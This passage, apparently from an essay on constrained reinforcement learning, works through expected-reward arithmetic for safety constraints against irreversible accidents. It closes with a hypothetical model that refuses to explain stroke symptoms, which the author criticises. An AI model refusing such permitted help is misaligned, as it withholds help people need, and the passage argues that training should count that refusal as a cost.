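Irreversible harm is a better reason for caution. Suppose a system earns 1 unit of reward a day and has a 0.1% chance each day of an accident that ends its use for good. On average it earns about 1,000 units before that happens. If a constraint halves the risk and reduces the daily reward to 0.6, the average total rises to about 1,200, so the constraint is worth a 40% cut in daily reward even before counting the damage from the accident itself. The case for caution is stronger when the probability of rare accidents is unknown, because a developer who has seen no accidents in 1,000 days still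 cannot rule out a daily risk of 0.3%.

The calculation works only if the constraint halves the risk. Tetteh and Fleming tested navigation robots that lost most of their reward and stayed unsafe. A constraint based on a KL set cannot reduce a danger that is missing from the data. If the constraint guarded only against the implausible worst cases that Tsang and Shehadeh criticize, the daily reward would fall to 0.6 and the risk would stay at 0.1%, for a total of 600.

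Caution can also cause irreversible harm. A model that refuses to explain the symptoms of a stroke may cause someone to miss the hours in which treatment works. If the cost model scores every refusal as zero, that harm never enters the constraint, and training will treat refusal as safe however strict or robust the limit is. Giving harmful refusals a positive cost would at least let training balance the two dangers.
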